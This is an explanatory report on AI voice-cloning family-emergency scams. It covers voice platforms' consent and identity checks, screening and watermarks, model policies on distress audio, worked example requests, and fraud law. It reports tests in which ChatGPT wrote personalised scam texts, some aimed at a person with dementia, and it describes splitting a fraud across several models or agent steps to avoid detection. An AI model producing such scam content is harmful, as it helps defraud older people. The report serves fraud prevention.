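Police can arrest a courier at the door only if they know about the pickup in time. The target may become suspicious while the courier is on the way, but callers often make a second demand, which gives police a better opportunity. The father in Bedford, New Hampshire, went to the police because of a second demand.

The police caught Oumar Diallo only after the families had paid. Such arrests may not stop the callers, who can recruit someone else. There appear to be no published figures on how often police catch couriers before they leave with the money.

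Rideshare companies could warn drivers about parcels collected from older people's homes, since some groups use drivers who don't know what they are carrying. A driver who becomes suspicious can refuse the parcel and call the police. Victims who send cash by post have more time to stop it, because if they reach the relative that evening they can still ask the carrier to stop the delivery.

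## What voice platforms permit and what they check

The main companies that sell synthetic voices prohibit fraud and cloning without consent, but they differ in how much they check. A consent check, in which the platform tests whether the speaker agreed to the cloning, is the control most likely to stop a fraudster from copying a relative's voice. It has no effect on generic synthetic voices or crying sounds, because these don't copy a real person. Platform checks also don't apply to openly released models, which people can run on their own computers.

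### What the rules cover

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four voice companies, ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Her letters, published by the Joint Economic Committee, refer to policies at all four against fraud or other unlawful use, and against cloning a voice without permission. Companies that sell AI more broadly have similar rules. OpenAI prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also rules out scams. A fake family emergency call breaks the rules against fraud whether the voice is cloned or generic, because the caller lies to get money.

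ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated on October 9, treats even a failed attempt to break its rules as a violation. It also applies to people who use the company's technology through a reseller, in another company's app or on their own equipment. Speechify's terms, as quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prohibit "deceptive or misleading voice clones" made without the speaker's explicit consent. That wording covers clones used for fraud, though it may not cover unauthorised clones that deceive nobody.

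The rules on children's voices vary more. ElevenLabs prohibits cloning a minor's voice. Hassan asked the other three companies whether they permit it, which suggests her staff found no such ban in their terms.

ElevenLabs also bars generic child voices from its Voice Library, including adults' imitations of children, because they could be used to harm or exploit, according to its page *Can Children's or Child-Like Voices Be Added to the Voice Library?* It does offer teenage voices. Its *school boy AI voice generator* includes one that sounds about 16 to 18, and the youngest age suggested in *Voice Design*, its guide to creating a voice from a written description, is "adolescent". Fish Audio, another voice company, offers a ready-made voice called "Child" in *Create studio quality Child voice in seconds*, with sample lines about toys, school and a newborn lamb. Such a voice can be used in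 cartoons, audiobooks and language lessons.

No voice company appears to have a rule that names distress audio. ElevenLabs' *Child and Kid Crying Sound Effects* advertises hundreds of crying sounds, some with words, and the company also markets screaming voices for video games and horror films. ElevenLabs permits these sounds but bans fraud in general, so using one to demand a ransom would break its rules.

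A ban on crying sounds would inconvenience film-makers and game designers and do little against fraudsters, who can easily find recordings of real crying. Still, it is odd that ElevenLabs keeps child-like voices out of its library because of the risk of misuse but offers the sound of children in distress. One possible reason is that a library voice can read any text, whereas a downloaded sound effect is fixed. That difference matters less than usual in family emergency fraud because, according to the South Korean regulator, parents fall for indistinct crying that could be any child's, which a fixed recording can supply.

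### Who the customer is

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing non-profit, assessed six voice-cloning products. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The table combines the consent findings reported by eWeek with the identity findings reported by Claburn of The Register.

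| Product | Consent check beyond a tick-box | Asked for more than a name and email address |
|---|---|---|
| Descript | Yes | No |
| ElevenLabs | No | Yes |
| Lovo | No | No |
| PlayHT | No | No |
| Resemble AI | Yes | Yes |
| Speechify | No | No |

Only Resemble AI did both. A "yes" in the table does not mean the check was strong, since Biometric Update reports that Consumer Reports found the safeguards of five of the six products easy to bypass.

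A company learns very little about a customer from a name and an email address. A stricter identity check may deter some fraudsters, and it gives the police somewhere to start if a fraud comes to light. It also makes it harder for a banned customer to come back, though neither kind of check can detect a scam.

ElevenLabs vets customers when they sign up, according to its *Safety* page. Only users who have verified their accounts with billing details can clone voices, according to an older safety page. In 2025 the company charged $5, which Biometric Update did not consider much of a barrier. The fee will not deter a scammer who hopes to get $20,000, but the payment leaves a record. When the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify for its complaint, the company required only an email address to open an account. The federation argues that checking phone numbers or identity documents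 would cost Speechify little.

Such checks also burden honest customers. Many people use synthetic speech because they have trouble reading, and Speechify's founder, Cliff Weitzman, started the company to help with his own dyslexia. Several of the blind people whom Oommen and Sharma interviewed struggled to take the selfies and document photographs that websites required. A company could avoid most of this harm by checking identity only when a customer wants to clone a voice, and not when they just want an article read aloud.

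### Whether the speaker agreed

On some platforms, users tick a box to confirm that the speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned. This may remind an honest customer to ask permission, but a fraudster will simply tick the box. Consumer Reports found that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo relied on tick-boxes. A year earlier, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* had reached a similar conclusion about most of eight cloning tools, including those from VEED and a smaller company, VoCloner.

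A real consent check needs the speaker to take part. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released AI models, proposes one way to do this. The software shows the speaker a sentence they have never said before and a statement of consent that names the cloning model. The speaker reads both directly into a microphone. The new sentence ties the consent to that occasion, so an old recording cannot count as agreement. Hugging Face acknowledges that the design is not foolproof and suggests later versions could also compare the voice giving consent with the voice in the sample.

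Requiring speakers to read a consent sentence aloud would stop a fraudster who has a video of somebody's granddaughter but cannot get her to read the sentence, and it would do so before any fake audio is made. It would protect a child in the same way, without the platform having to work out the speaker's age. Without a consent check, a ban on cloning minors' voices is harder to enforce, because the company has to judge from a recording whether the speaker is 17 or 19. But a child who reads a sentence aloud may not understand what it permits, so a company would still need a separate rule for minors whose voices someone wants to clone for an honest purpose.

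According to ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*, customers can make a professional clone, the company's highest-quality type, only of their own voice, and must pass a verification process. Even with another person's permission, a customer cannot clone that person's voice. The other person has to make the clone in their own account and can then share it privately. ElevenLabs also offers faster "instant" clones, but its current safety page mentions this kind of verification only for professional ones. The company already had voice verification for its high-quality clones when it published its older safety page, so it is hard to judge how much its checks have improved since the Consumer Reports test.

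Speechify shows users a script to read aloud, which looks like a consent check, but the federation found that the software did not compare the recording with the script. In practice, the step protects families no better than a tick-box. The federation calls it deceptive because a customer would reasonably assume that it protects people from unauthorised cloning.

The federation also objects to Speechify's marketing, which claimed to "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling a loved one's voice. The federation reads this as encouragement to clone people without their knowledge. That goes a little far, since a customer could ask the loved one first, but the marketing didn't remind customers to do so.

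Strict checks would exclude some people with good reasons to clone a voice. ElevenLabs says its technology gives voices back to people who have lost them through accident or illness. These people cannot read a verification sentence into a microphone and may have only old recordings. A company can make exceptions for them, but staff would then have to examine medical or family evidence case by case.

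### Blocked voices

Some platforms refuse to clone particular people. According to GZERO Media, an ElevenLabs user made the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, and the company banned the account and then drew up a list of "no-go" voices, starting with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. The company now blocks celebrities and other voices it considers high-risk. Speechify seems to have had no such block when the federation tested it. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire message.

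A list of this kind does not protect a private child. The company has no sample of the child's voice to compare with an upload and no reason to expect anyone to copy it. Adding private people to the list would also create a problem of scale. If $q$ is the probability that the software wrongly matches an innocent customer's voice to any one entry, and the list has $N$ entries, the probability $P$ that the customer wrongly matches at least one is

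$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

Suppose $q$ is one in 100,000. With 1,000 celebrities on the list, the software would wrongly block about 1% of customers. With a million private people, it would block almost everyone. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. Better software would still have this problem if the list grew to cover a whole country. The company would also have to store voice samples from millions of families, and a thief who stole them could use them for voice-cloning fraud. A consent check avoids both problems because it compares the sample with the voice of one person, who is present.

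### Screening what users generate

Unlike the target or the bank, a voice platform can examine fake speech before the target hears it. ElevenLabs uses classifiers, human reviewers and internal investigations to look for violations. Google also uses both automated systems and human review.

The federation gave Speechify a series of scripts based on known scams and published four of them. In one, a frightened grandchild has been arrested after a car accident, needs $5,000 for bail and begs the grandmother not to tell the parents. Others imitate a delivery company, the tax authorities and a boss who wants gift cards. Speechify read all of them aloud in both stock and cloned voices. The federation says it did so in a "breathless, panicked voice" and without any warning or restriction.

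In these tests, Speechify did not block obvious scam scripts when users entered them. It may have reviewed them later, but the federation cites a privacy policy under which employees do not monitor user content and terms of service that mention no systematic review. The federation relies on its own tests rather than a scam traced to the company, so its evidence shows that Speechify could have helped a fraudster but doesn't show how often this happened.

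Screening should catch a complete script of this kind fairly easily, since an arrest, a demand for bail and a request for secrecy seldom appear together in an audiobook. It is less likely to catch the few words that many family emergency calls use. The brief apology that Deborah Del Mastro heard, for example, would look like dialogue from a thriller. Live voice conversion uses no typed script, so the company would have to examine the speech as it arrives.

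The company can look at context as well as the words. An account that has just cloned a private person's voice and uses it only to plead for help deserves more attention than one that produces a whole radio play. ElevenLabs says it reviews possible violations in context, including the purpose of the content and the surrounding circumstances. False alarms matter less here than on a target's phone because staff can check before the company acts, but their time is limited. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs had about 40 people in January 2024, five of whom worked on moderating content. Google and OpenAI are far larger, but voice is only a small part of what they have to monitor.

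### Watermarks, tracing and bans

A watermark is most useful after a scam, if somebody has recorded the call. According to the software company Fora Soft, ElevenLabs has introduced a service that lets other programs check for its watermark, ahead of a December 2 EU deadline for marking AI content. ElevenLabs also supports C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a media file, but that record is lost in a phone call, which transmits only the sound.

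Without a watermark, an investigator can try the company's public classifier, which estimates whether ElevenLabs' technology produced a clip. The older safety page lists 99% precision, meaning that 99% of flagged clips came from ElevenLabs, and 80% recall, meaning that the tool misses one in five ElevenLabs clips. If half the test clips came from ElevenLabs, these figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others, which would make a match strong evidence. However, both figures are for unmodified samples, and a phone line modifies the audio of every call.

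The Biden case shows how tracing works when a recording exists. The security company Pindrop cleaned up a recording of the call, and ElevenLabs' classifier rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs technology. ElevenLabs' *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload* also claims that the company can instantly trace any audio from its models to the user who generated it. In a family emergency scam, however, there is usually no recording to trace.

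Police could also start with a caller they have arrested. If they find that he has an account with a voice company, its records might show which voices he cloned and what he made them say. That would supply the evidence of AI use that the well-known cases lack. Whether this works depends on how long the company keeps its records and whether the account can be traced to a real person, which is another reason for companies to check identity.

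A company normally bans a user after noticing a violation. A fraudster needs only a few seconds of speech to frighten a family, so the ban may come too late for that family, though it can still protect others. On its older page, ElevenLabs promised to permanently ban anyone who violated its policies, but on its current page it reserves bans for "persistent or serious violators". An attempt to extort money with a fake kidnapping would presumably count as serious.

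ElevenLabs also says it refers criminal activity to the police, which its policy permits when the law requires it or to prevent a serious risk of harm offline. A company that discovers a cloned plea for bail usually will not know whom the user plans to call, so it can report the account but can seldom warn the family.

### What the companies have disclosed

The companies describe their controls but publish little about how well they work. In her letters, first reported in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), Hassan asked each company ten questions, including requests for some of the missing figures. She asked whether it screens for phrases common in scams, how many users it has banned, how it stops them from returning, and whether the police can check a watermark. She also asked whether users must explain why they want to clone a voice, and who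 is liable under the contract if they misuse it.

One question is how many attempts at cloning without consent the company detected before it generated the clone, and how many only afterwards. The answers would show how often the controls prevent a fake rather than record it. But they would leave out attempts the company never noticed, so a platform with poor detection could report few violations and look safer than a careful one.

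Hassan asked each company what it does to stop users from cloning a minor's voice or, if it allows this, to prevent misuse. She also asked about generic child voices that users generate or choose from a library. In her letter to ElevenLabs, she named its "adolescent" voices and cited its page of schoolboy voices. She criticised three of the companies for voices or advice that might suit romance scams, such as voices labelled "flirty". She did not mention crying or screaming in any of her questions.

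The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) describes the letters as part of a wider investigation that also covers federal agencies, satellite internet providers and dating platforms. None of the four companies appears to have published its answers.

The response to Consumer Reports was mixed. Several of the six companies defended their practices when asked, according to Claburn, but five did not immediately reply to The Register. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), working with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. The federation says Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions and argues that the company has known since that inquiry that its tick-box was inadequate. The complaint gives the federation's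 side of the dispute, but a regulator could easily repeat its tests of scripts and consent.

### Openly released models

Some developers publish their voice models for anyone to download. A person who runs one on their own computer does not open an account, and no company sees the voice sample or the text. The developer may include a watermark or a consent check, but cannot ensure that every user keeps it. The developer also cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

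Critics of platform checks can therefore argue that they inconvenience honest customers while criminals go elsewhere. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepted that open-source cloning software complicates matters but told The Register that pushing American companies to do better was still worthwhile. Which side is right depends largely on how many fraudsters would switch. If $u$ is the share of cloned-voice scams that use a commercial platform, $b$ is the share of those that better checks would block, and $s$ is the share of blocked fraudsters who go on to use an open model, then the checks reduce cloned-voice scams by

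$$R = u\,b\,(1-s)$$

Suppose 80% of cloned-voice scams use commercial platforms and better checks would block half of those. If half of the blocked fraudsters switched to an open model, cloned-voice scams would fall by 20%. If nine in ten switched, they would fall by only 4%. Nobody appears to have published reliable figures for any of these three quantities. Family emergency scams as a whole would fall by even less, because some fraudsters who gave up on cloning would use an actor or a stock recording.

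Some evidence suggests that many would not switch. The call centres in court cases relied on people reading scripts, which suggests that these groups choose methods that are easy to teach new staff. The NCC Group team managed live voice conversion on an ordinary laptop, but its members were security specialists. The New Orleans magician who made the fake Biden call used a commercial service. He is only one example, but the maker is rarely known.

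This reason will weaken as open models become easier to install and need less audio. It is also weaker for a large criminal group, which can hire one person with technical skill to serve all its callers. Checks on commercial platforms are most likely to stop people acting alone or in small groups who want a clone the same day and have nobody to set up the software. Even if the checks stop few others, the records they create can help the police investigate fraudsters who stay on the platforms.

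Open models also serve some uses better than commercial platforms do. Someone losing their speech to illness can keep a copy of their voice at home without depending on a company's prices or survival. Researchers who build detectors need models they can examine. For the most capable models, the developer's main chance to limit misuse comes before release, as when Meta withheld Voicebox. A developer who publishes a model can still add a consent check to the public demonstration, as Hugging Face proposes. This would cover people who try the model in a browser without downloading it.

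## How generative models should treat requests for distress audio

A film editor and a fraudster may use the same words to ask a generative model for a sob. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban fraud, but none of them appears to have a rule against crying or frightened voices as such, so their models have to rely on context to handle most requests. Refusing does the most good when someone wants to copy a private person's voice, but it does little when they want a generic sob, which they can find in a sound library.

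### Who needs distress audio

Films and audio dramas often include crying and screaming, and games need many versions of the same scream so that players don't notice it repeating. Real performers can't always supply these sounds. California lets a baby under six months old work on a set for only 20 minutes a day, and babies can't cry on cue. In a scene about abuse, a synthetic voice could spare a child actor from performing the distress.

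Engineers want artificial cries to train infant-cry classifiers. Detection researchers would need synthetic sobs and children's voices to test their software, so a model that refused every request for distress audio would hinder one of the defences against this fraud.

Nursing students can practise on mannequins that cry, and trainee emergency call handlers have to learn to get an address from a panicking caller. Recordings of real emergency calls are realistic, but they contain some of the worst minutes of a person's life and don't let trainees practise asking questions. A synthetic caller could answer those questions and become calmer or more frantic depending on how the trainee handled the call.

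Among legitimate uses of distress audio, fraud-awareness lessons most resemble the fraud itself. A teacher who wants older people to hear what a grandparent scam sounds like needs a recording of a sobbing grandson who says he has crashed a car and asks for bail money.

### Signs of risk in a request

Each of the usual warning signs also turns up in honest requests.

| Feature of the request | Use to a fraudster | Honest request that shares it |
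|---|---|---|
| A real person's voice | Relatives may recognise it even in calm speech | A patient who is losing the ability to speak |
| No sign that the person agreed | The imitated person can't warn anyone | Political satire |
| A plea for money or secrecy | It brings in the payment and discourages a call-back | A crime drama |
| A named target | It fits the audio to one family | A birthday message |
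| Telephone effects | They can hide flaws in the voice | A phone scene in a film |
| Live use | The voice can answer questions | Training for call handlers |

A request for telephone effects is the weakest sign of fraud, because a clip played into a real call picks up the phone sound anyway, while a film editor has to add it. A named target is more telling, especially if the user also gives a phone number. Writers name their characters too, but they rarely need to tell a model where a real relative lives.

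The signs of fraud matter most in combination. Each sign alone can have an innocent explanation, such as a patient who needs a cloned voice or a crime novel that includes a plea for bail, but people rarely have an honest reason to clone a private person's voice and use it to beg that person's grandmother for money.

A fraudster can hide the combination by having one model write the plea and another produce the sobs, then joining them with ordinary audio software. Neither model can detect this from its own request, but the company can if both requests come from the same account.

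### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using a person's voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Using a cloned voice to plead for bail money clearly breaks that rule, but an obvious parody may not. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans content for scams, extortion and social engineering, as well as deceptive practices that exploit people because of their age or disability. It also bans impersonating real people to mislead others, but allows parody, satire and fiction if the user clearly discloses them. Google's policy prohibits impersonation meant to deceive, but the company may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work.

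Besides these rules for users, the companies publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse help it would otherwise give. In OpenAI's example, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy.

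OpenAI treats shoplifting in a similar way. Its models can give a shopkeeper a list of common methods to look out for, but should not give tips to someone who wants to get away with theft. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, and regards this as misuse by the person rather than misbehaviour by the model. It takes the same view of scams. Because scams depend on what people do with the content afterwards, OpenAI considers them hard to prevent through a model's behaviour and relies mainly on measures outside the model.

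The only content OpenAI prohibits in every context is sexual content involving minors. OpenAI also restricts extreme gore, including "violent visceral noises" in audio, with exceptions for art, news and science. Neither rule covers the ordinary sound of a baby crying.

OpenAI lets its models translate or edit restricted material a user supplies, and tells them to assume the user has the right to supply it. That assumption is riskier for a voice than for most documents, because a fraudster can supply a video of somebody's granddaughter. But the permission does not cover help with illicit acts, so it would not justify turning the video into a plea for bail money once the purpose was clear.

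The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also told models always to use a preset voice, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Such a rule prevents cloning regardless of what the user says, but a preset voice can still sob and ask for money. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since October 2025, and the changes announced in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention fraud or voices.

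Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, relies more on judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how much its help adds to what is freely available, and whether the people at risk have consented. Claude usually can't check who is asking, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Stated intentions still count, so Claude should explain how to reset a bank password, but not to somebody who says they want to reset their grandmother's and steal her money.

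### Whether chatbots write scam messages

A model may not follow its published rules. In *Scamplified*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2025) describes asking ChatGPT for urgent text messages that requested a bitcoin transfer. When Winters asked for personalised versions, ChatGPT wrote 30 messages using common American names and cities, and real hospitals in those cities. Winters then expanded the set to 100. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony for the Senate's committee on ageing, reproduces another result from the 2025 report, in which ChatGPT wrote scam texts aimed at a person with suspected dementia.

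These examples show that a popular chatbot would write obvious scam messages for older people in 2025, but they don't show how often it refused. Winters cites a broader measure, AIR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark in which chatbots did not reliably block clear requests for material to use in fraud. Winters also notes that refusals seem to vary with the user, the time and the exact wording.

The evidence is rather old. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model when *Scamplified* came out, was removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, five months before Winters testified. Newer models may refuse more often, although Winters expects them to refuse less often because several companies have loosened their moderation. Outsiders may have to break the companies' rules to find out, since OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic prohibits bypassing its safeguards without authorisation.

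In *Scam operations* (2025), OpenAI reported banning accounts tied to fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The networks had used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. Translation may be the most useful of these to a group without fluent speakers of the target's language.

Winters wants companies to limit what their models produce, and compares OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use to a "pinky promise". The argument is strong when a request makes its purpose clear, as a request for a text aimed at somebody with dementia probably does, but weaker when the request is for a message that an honest person might also send, such as one saying that a relative is in hospital and needs a call.

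### Refusing all realistic child distress

One possible policy is to refuse to generate any realistic audio of a child in distress. The rule is easy to state and hard to talk a model out of, because claiming the audio is for a film or a charity doesn't change the answer. It also covers generic crying, which a consent check can't stop. Supporters can add that film-makers lose little, because sound libraries already sell recordings of real children crying.

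But fraudsters can use the same libraries, so the more easily film-makers can do without the model, the less fraud the policy prevents. The policy also misses most grandparent scams, because the supposed relative is usually old enough to drive. It would also hurt people who can't replace the model with a library, such as researchers who need synthetic cries to test a detector.

The policy makes more sense for a company that sells a simple consumer app with few professional users. Its staff may not judge context well, and its honest customers would rarely notice the restriction.

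### Requiring consent for clones

Another policy is to allow generic distress sounds but refuse to clone anyone's voice without verified consent. A contributor to Fortune (2024) argued that companies should not release products that make deepfakes of people without their consent. The contributor also proposed labels telling people how a company will use their likeness, and where and for how long the company will store it.

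The main advantage of this policy is that a company can check consent much more easily than intent. A fraudster can invent a charity to justify a request, but can't easily get the imitated person to read out a new sentence. The policy also respects the imitated person, who has an interest in how others use their voice even if nobody loses money. Most honest users can meet the requirement quickly.

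Requiring consent from the person being imitated does not address generic voices. A strict version would also block satire of politicians, who are unlikely to agree to it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by focusing on deception, but a model then has to judge whether listeners will believe the voice is real.

The speaker's consent also doesn't protect the listener from fraud. A grandson could agree to have his voice cloned and then use the clone to cheat his grandmother.

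### Judging each request by its context

A model could base its response on the full context of a request. It could then refuse to generate a generic voice begging a named grandmother for bail, but still produce the same words for a radio play. OpenAI and Anthropic both tend to favour this approach in their documents on model behaviour.

Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this approach in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*. They identified 82 risks from synthetic voices, using 569 incidents, 1,067 direct reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. They argue that safeguards should depend on how exposed people are, because a celebrity may have lawyers and a platform's cooperation, while less famous people often have neither. On this view, a model should be at least as careful with a schoolgirl's voice as with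 a celebrity's.

Judging requests by their context is difficult because the user supplies most of it. Fraudsters can lie, reword a request that fails or divide it among several models. Honest users may not think to explain themselves, and some will resent having to. Decisions will also vary, so two film students with the same project may get different answers.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

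Refusing a request prevents some fraud and inconveniences some honest people. Let $p$ be the share of people making a particular kind of request who intend fraud, $h$ the average harm that each of them would do with the audio, $c$ the share of that harm that a refusal would prevent, and $b$ the cost of a refusal to an honest user. Refusing does more good than harm if

$$p\,c\,h > (1-p)\,b, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{b}{b + c\,h}$$

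The value of $c$, the share of harm that a refusal prevents, depends on how easily a fraudster can get similar audio elsewhere. Suppose the average harm is $2,000 and a refusal costs an honest user $20. Refusing to generate a wordless sob might prevent only 1% of the harm, so it would be justified only if more than half of the people asking were fraudsters. Refusing to generate a generic voice pleading for bail might prevent 5%, which would lower that threshold to about 17%. Refusing to clone a private person's voice might prevent 50%, which would lower it to about 2%.

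The same figures show how much a warning sign should count. If one in 1,000 people who ask for audio of a crying teenager is a fraudster, and a plea for bail money appears in 80% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the honest ones, a request with that plea has about a 4% chance of being fraudulent. That is high enough to justify refusing an unverified voice clone, but not a generic voice. If the user also names a real grandmother and wants her to keep the call secret, the chance could easily pass 17%.

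Nobody has measured these quantities, and a dollar figure leaves out the terror that the call causes. The harm could be much larger if the fraudster reused one clip for hundreds of calls. But the order of the thresholds is fairly certain, because a clone of a particular person's voice is harder to find elsewhere than a recording of someone sobbing.

Refusing a request will not stop everyone, even when the request is for a voice clone. Sharma and colleagues mention two free voice-cloning programs, Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS, that people can run on their own computers. Criminals also sell chatbots without restrictions. Winters reports that the seller of one, FraudGPT, claimed more than 3,000 subscribers, though sellers have reason to exaggerate.

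Companies could reduce the burden on honest users by giving approved professionals more freedom. OpenAI already grants some partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies. But a film studio can negotiate an exception more easily than a student can, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating AI's benefits "in the hands of a few".

The best policy for a general-purpose model is probably to require verified consent for realistic clones of private people and to judge other distress audio by context. A complete ban on generating children's crying would do more harm to honest users than it would prevent, at least while recordings are so easy to find.

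### Six requests

Questions about the work are more useful than asking users whether they plan a fraud, which fraudsters will deny. The answers help the model produce a better result and sometimes reveal a problem.

A film editor might ask a model for thirty seconds of a newborn crying in the next room. The model should make it, because the cry copies nobody's voice and a fraudster could download a recording of a real one faster. The model might ask how old the baby is, how upset it should sound and whether the crying stops when somebody comes in.

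A request for the sound of a toddler screaming during a beating would be harder to judge. OpenAI's exception for art could cover it if the sound belongs to a scene. Some people would still refuse, because the clip could circulate without the film and sound like a recording of real abuse. Others would answer that drama has long dealt with cruelty to children, and that no child is hurt in making a synthetic scream.

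An engineer asks for 5,000 cries labelled as hunger, pain or isolation for a baby-monitor dataset. The number isn't suspicious, since a fraudster needs only one cry. The labels are a bigger problem because listeners can't reliably tell hunger, isolation and discomfort apart. A synthetic "hunger cry" may therefore differ from the other cries in ways that real hunger cries don't, and a monitor trained on it might display "hungry" when the baby is ill.

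The model should explain this and offer cries that vary in loudness and in the baby's age, mixed with household noise, which could help a monitor detect crying. There is better evidence that pain cries sound different from cries of milder discomfort, so the engineer could also try making the monitor distinguish the two. Either way, the engineer should test the monitor on real babies' cries before selling it.

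The engineer should also check the terms of use. OpenAI forbids using its output to train substitutes for its own models, but a cry classifier is unlikely to count as one. Anthropic has a broader ban on training AI models with its output, so the engineer could need its permission. Anthropic also restricts software that infers people's emotions, with an exception for medical and safety purposes that might cover a baby monitor.

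Suppose a charity asks a model for a simulated grandparent scam call to play at a workshop, with a sobbing grandson followed by a fake lawyer. The model should help, using generic voices and invented names, because the charity wants to prevent the crime, like a shopkeeper who asks how shoplifters work. It could suggest a spoken introduction, pauses for discussion and an ending in which the grandmother hangs up and calls her grandson. It should ask who will hear the recording, because somebody who has lost money to such a call may need a warning beforehand.

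A fraudster could pose as the charity and cut the introduction and the pauses. The model should therefore offer only what would be acceptable if the requester were lying. An ordinary script meets that test because the scam's plot is already well known. The lesson doesn't need help with choosing victims or getting past a particular bank's questions, and such help would fail the test.

The charity should not get voice clones of its members' grandchildren or help with surprise calls to members' homes. People can reasonably disagree about how realistic the sobbing should be. A frightening recording may be more memorable, but nobody has shown that it prepares people better than a calm description.

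For a family drill, a mother uploads a video of her 12-year-old daughter and asks for a voice clone that cries "Help me, Grandpa". She wants to see whether the girl's grandfather remembers the family code word. A fraudster would send the same video and ask for the same words, and a model can't verify that the user is the girl's mother.

If a mother asks a model to clone her daughter's voice in distress so that the grandfather can practise handling a scam call, the model should decline and suggest that the daughter make the call herself. Her real voice is more realistic than any clone, and the family needs no software. Refusing therefore barely inconveniences an honest mother, so it is justified even if fraudsters send very few of these requests. The model can still write the daughter's lines, plan the drill and help the grandfather practise calling back. The family should tell him beforehand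 that a practice call is coming, since a sudden scream could terrify him.

The answer is less clear if the daughter is 25 and passes a consent check. Some people would allow the clone because she controls her own voice. Others would also want the grandfather's agreement because the call will frighten him. If both agree, there is little reason to refuse, though the daughter could still phone him herself.

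A user requests fifteen seconds of a generic teenage boy sobbing and asking for bail money, and gives no explanation. Reasonable people are likely to disagree most about this request. Under OpenAI's principle of assuming good intentions, the model should comply. A more cautious company might refuse, because a scammer could use the clip unedited to open a grandparent scam.

When a user requests audio of a boy pleading for help over the phone, a model can take a middle course between complying and refusing. It can ask whom the boy is calling and what happens next, then offer a short scene with both sides of the conversation. A writer may prefer the scene. This offers only slight protection because a fraudster can extract the boy's lines, but a flat refusal offers little more when a teenager, or an adult who sounds like one, can record the same plea in a minute.

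A user might ask for audio of a distressed boy, then add that he must call a real woman "Grandma Ruth", beg her not to tell his father and leave gaps for her answers. The model should stop at that point, but it could offer a scene with invented people instead. If the user admits wanting the woman's money, the model should refuse without offering an alternative.

If a user gives an AI agent a grandmother's phone number and tells it to cry, pretend to be her grandson and ask for $5,000, the agent should refuse, whatever voice it would use. Here the user is asking the agent to carry out the fraud, whereas the earlier requests leave time for a person to decide what to do with the audio.

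OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules fairly clearly prohibit this kind of fraud. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* prohibits deceiving others for financial gain and impersonating people without consent or a legal right. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) applies the company's ordinary rules to agents, and Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic also requires agents that talk directly to outside users to disclose that they are AI, which would ruin the impersonation.

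A user could split the fraud into steps that look harmless, such as finding a number, generating a voice and dialling. An agent that checks each step separately might miss the fraud, so it should review the whole task before it dials. If several agents share the work, the one that makes the call needs to know where the audio came from and what it is for.

The agent should not refuse every call about bail, because a user who really has been arrested may want it to call his grandmother. It could speak in an ordinary voice, say that it is an AI calling on his behalf, and ask her to contact the jail on a number she looks up herself. This would hardly hinder a real grandson, but a fraudster could no longer use sobbing or secrecy, or control whom she calls next.

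## What the law requires of callers and companies

A caller who invents an emergency to get money commits fraud, whether a person or software produced the crying. The law is less settled on what a voice-tool company owes the people its customers deceive. The imitated person has some rights over their voice, but these mostly concern advertising and publication and apply poorly to private phone calls.

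### What the caller is guilty of

Federal wire fraud, a common charge in these cases, carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant took part in a scheme to get money by lying, and that somebody used a phone call or other electronic message across a state or national border to carry it out. They don't have to show that anybody paid, or how the caller produced the voice. Similarly, under England's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false statement made for gain is a crime even if the listener hangs up.

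A virtual kidnapper also commits extortion. Federal law punishes anyone who threatens to injure or kidnap a person to get money, again with up to 20 years in prison if the threat crosses a border. The caller who demanded $1 million from Jennifer DeStefano and threatened to rape her daughter appears to have attempted extortion, even though DeStefano paid nothing and the police reportedly told her that nobody had committed a crime.

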